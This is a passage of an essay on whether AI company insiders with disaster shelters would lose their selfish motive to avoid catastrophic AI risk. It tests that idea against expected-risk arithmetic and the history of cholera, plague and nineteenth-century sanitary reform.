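Suppose a is 1% and the catastrophe would kill 30% of people, or about 2.5 billion. An insider with no special protection would tolerate a 3.3% chance of causing it. If a shelter cut q to 10%, the same insider would tolerate a 10% chance. The shelter would therefore raise the expected number of deaths the insider tolerates from about 80 million to about 250 million. But fear of dying is a weak safeguard even without a shelter, since the unprotected insider already accepts about 80 million expected deaths.

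A 10% risk of death is large for one person, about forty times the yearly death rate of educated American men of working age in 2005. But insiders face it only if the catastrophe happens, and they weigh it against money, influence and possibly a longer life. A 1% risk of death shortens the life of someone with forty years left by about five months on average. An insider who expected AI-designed medicines to add a year would take that risk even if they cared only about living longer.

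### Real protection and believed protection

Insiders can probably lower their risk in some catastrophes, but not by a reliable amount. Based on the average estimates in the previous section, fear of death would still motivate an insider about three-quarters as strongly as it would anyone else.

No shelter helps against extinction. Suppose a developer thinks a project has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of killing 30% of people. Without protection, the developer's own risk of dying is 3.5%. A shelter that fully protected the developer in the second case would lower it only to 2%.

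But people act on the risk they believe they face. An insider who believes a bunker cuts their risk of death to 10%, when the true figure is 68%, will be as bold as someone whose risk really is 10%, and will probably die if the catastrophe happens. Someone who underestimates a good refuge will stay cautious.

It is hard to tell what AI leaders believe about their own protection. Altman has prepared for disaster but has joked that a bunker would be no use against AI. Buying a shelter isn't strong evidence of confidence in it, because a billionaire might sensibly buy one costing a thousandth of their fortune even if it had only a small chance of working.

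### Do people act on personal risk?

Road safety offers a rough test of whether protected people endanger others. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that when American cars became safer for the people inside, drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians, which cancelled the benefit. Many later studies found a much smaller effect or none. Drivers may take slightly more risks when they are better protected, but habit, law and concern for others also affect how they drive.

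AI leaders have already accepted a danger that they could not escape. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on building more capable models. The leaders may think that rivals would build the same systems less carefully, or that their own work lowers the risk. Either way, fear of death hasn't stopped them, which weakens the shared-fate argument more than any bunker would. But it also suggests that a bunker would change their behaviour less than the formula implies.

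### Cholera and the case for self-interest

Nineteenth-century cholera is a better test, because rich people had partial protection and had to decide whether to pay to protect everyone else. Cholera is a bacterial infection spread mainly through contaminated food or water. According to Alfani in the American Economic Association's *The great reset* (2022), it killed 21,800 people in England and Wales in 1831 and 53,292, about 0.3% of the population, in 1848–49. He explains that death rates were much lower among the rich, who had better water. If partial protection removed the motive for prevention, the rich should have done nothing to improve the slums.

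Many cities built sewers and waterworks for rich and poor alike. In *Zorg en de staat* (1989), a history of the welfare state, the sociologist Abram de Swaan argues that cholera made city dwellers realize how much they depended on one another. At first it only made them more hostile to each other. Some slum dwellers thought the elite was poisoning them, while the rich blamed the filth and vices of the poor. But many people believed that disease travelled in foul air, which could drift from a slum into a wealthy street. Well-off citizens came to see other people's waste as a danger that no household could be sure of keeping out. Cities appointed sanitary inspectors, who imposed rules on rich landlords as well as poor tenants.

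If de Swaan is right, the mistaken theory that foul air spread disease helped by making the rich feel more exposed than they were. Fear of infection was only one motive in his account, since property owners also feared riots, revolt and crime.

### Plague, when the rich could leave

From the fifteenth century, Alfani argues, authorities shifted plague deaths towards the poor, partly by confining some of them in places where they easily caught the disease. A friar who fought the plague in Genoa in 1656–57 called the plague the work of providence, since God could not otherwise feed so many people. Alfani finds no evidence that officials were trying to exterminate the poor, but rich families who could flee had little reason to make poor districts healthier. During later cholera epidemics, by contrast, doctors' reports on unhealthy districts led to demands to improve them.

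This contrast fits de Swaan's account, but more changed than the ability to leave. Nobody in 1630 knew of a public work that would prevent plague, whereas clean water and sewers did reduce deaths from cholera. Italian elites who could flee plague still supported health boards, quarantines and isolation hospitals. Some of the rich also fled cholera, according to the historian Asa Briggs, quoted in the Morning Star.

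Early cholera policy could also be as harsh as plague policy. In 1832, amid suspicion that vagrants were spreading the disease, British authorities imprisoned 15,000 of them, compared with 7,000 in 1825, which made outbreaks in the prisons more likely. Edinburgh officials illegally set up cordons on the roads to stop vagrants.

### Did cholera build the sewers?

Cholera produced reform slowly, if at all. Chaplin's *Cities, sewers and poverty* (1999) dates effective action in Britain from the late 1860s, more than thirty years after the first epidemic. In the meantime, many upper- and middle-class families had moved to the suburbs and lost touch with conditions in the centre, which supports the view that protection leads to neglect. But the small businessmen who then dominated many councils lived in the polluted districts. They were preoccupied with avoiding bankruptcy and wouldn't vote for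 expensive works that might have saved their own lives.

*"Cholera Forcing" and the Urban Water Infrastructure* (Kappner, 2019) finds that the link between cholera and reform in Berlin was weak and ambiguous. Mistaken theories of the disease led to some projects that may have made the city less healthy. *The Overrated Effect of Cholera and Typhoid Fever on Sanitary Reform* (Pichler-Baumgartner, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about Linz, Austria. *Water, Politics, and Disease* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) compares 77 Prussian cities and finds that some of those hit hard by the 1866 epidemic soon built waterworks, while others waited until the 1890s.

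*Private Interest in the Public Good* (Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner, 2026) provides the best evidence that cholera did speed up reform. It estimates that the 1866 epidemic raised a German city's yearly chance of building waterworks by about 35%, from 1.1% to roughly 1.5%. To check that cholera was the cause, it uses troop movements in the Austro-Prussian War, which carried the disease to some cities for reasons unrelated to their water supply.

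This study supports economic self-interest, rather than fear of death, as a motive. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner conclude that business elites wanted to avoid losing skilled workers in future epidemics. Agricultural elites, who depended less on such workers, were less willing to pay. AI insiders also depend on other people's work, for survival as well as profit. Insiders who understood this would have a selfish reason to keep the rest of society alive.

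### Who voted for the spending

If the rich feared for their own lives, the councils they controlled should have spent the most on sanitation. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta found some support for this in about 75 English and Welsh boroughs (*The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, 2008). Widening the vote reduced spending until about 40% of men could vote, and raised it after that. They say urban elites drove the sanitation improvements and middle-class taxpayers resisted them.

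Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found the opposite pattern in 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. Spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, and peaked when about half of men could vote. It then fell by up to about a quarter of the median as poorer men joined the electorate. Chapman suggests that poor voters needed the money for essentials such as food. He also reran the earlier analysis and found that its results differed because it covered fewer towns, so his result is probably the more reliable. It counts against the idea that rich English voters led the increase in spending.

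In Germany, rich voters had more power, and cities still invested heavily in sanitation. Many cities let the richest taxpayers, who together paid a third of the taxes, elect a third of the council. In Essen between 1886 and 1894, the head of the Krupp industrial family alone chose a third of the council. These elites also wanted water for their factories and healthy workers to run them. In a wider survey, *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective*, Gallardo-Albarrán (2024) writes that elites may have demanded sanitation when they felt their lives were at stake, but that the importance of this motive is unclear.

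### When the well-off can protect only themselves

The inference looks stronger where well-off people could get clean water without paying for everyone's. Gallardo-Albarrán's survey describes research on racially segregated American cities, which built waterworks earlier than other cities but later connected a smaller share of their residents. One explanation is that planners saved money by leaving out Black neighbourhoods. Typhoid also took longer to decline there.

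Chaplin makes a similar argument about India in the late twentieth century. The middle class put little pressure on governments to improve sanitation for the poor, because it had secured most of the state's urban services for itself and because antibiotics and insecticides usually contained epidemics in the slums. Officials tended to act only when an epidemic threatened, as in 1994, when thousands of people fled an outbreak of plague in the city of Surat. This is the closest parallel to an elite that neglects a danger because it feels safe. But Chaplin also blames weak, corrupt local government and the lack of organised pressure from poor workers, so we can't tell from this case how much the protection itself mattered.

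AI insiders have much more to lose from prevention than most of these elites did. A sewer cost a rich ratepayer a small part of their income, but a long pause in AI development could cost a founder most of a fortune. The merchants of Hamburg are a closer match, because they profited from trade that quarantine would have interrupted. Hamburg's elites favoured the foul-air theory of cholera, which made quarantine seem pointless. The city had discussed filtering its water since 1852, but it was still piping unfiltered water from the river Elbe when cholera arrived in 1892. More than 8,000 people died, while neighbouring cities with filters had only a few cases. The merchants lived in Hamburg themselves, but sharing the danger didn't make them careful enough.

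Critics of the shared-fate argument can therefore reasonably argue that partial protection weakens it, and that false confidence in a shelter weakens it just as much. Defenders can reply, also with good reason, that protection is poor in most severe catastrophes and useless against extinction, so a well-informed insider still has a strong selfish reason for caution. Good evidence about how private shelters fail would strengthen that reason only for insiders who believed the evidence.
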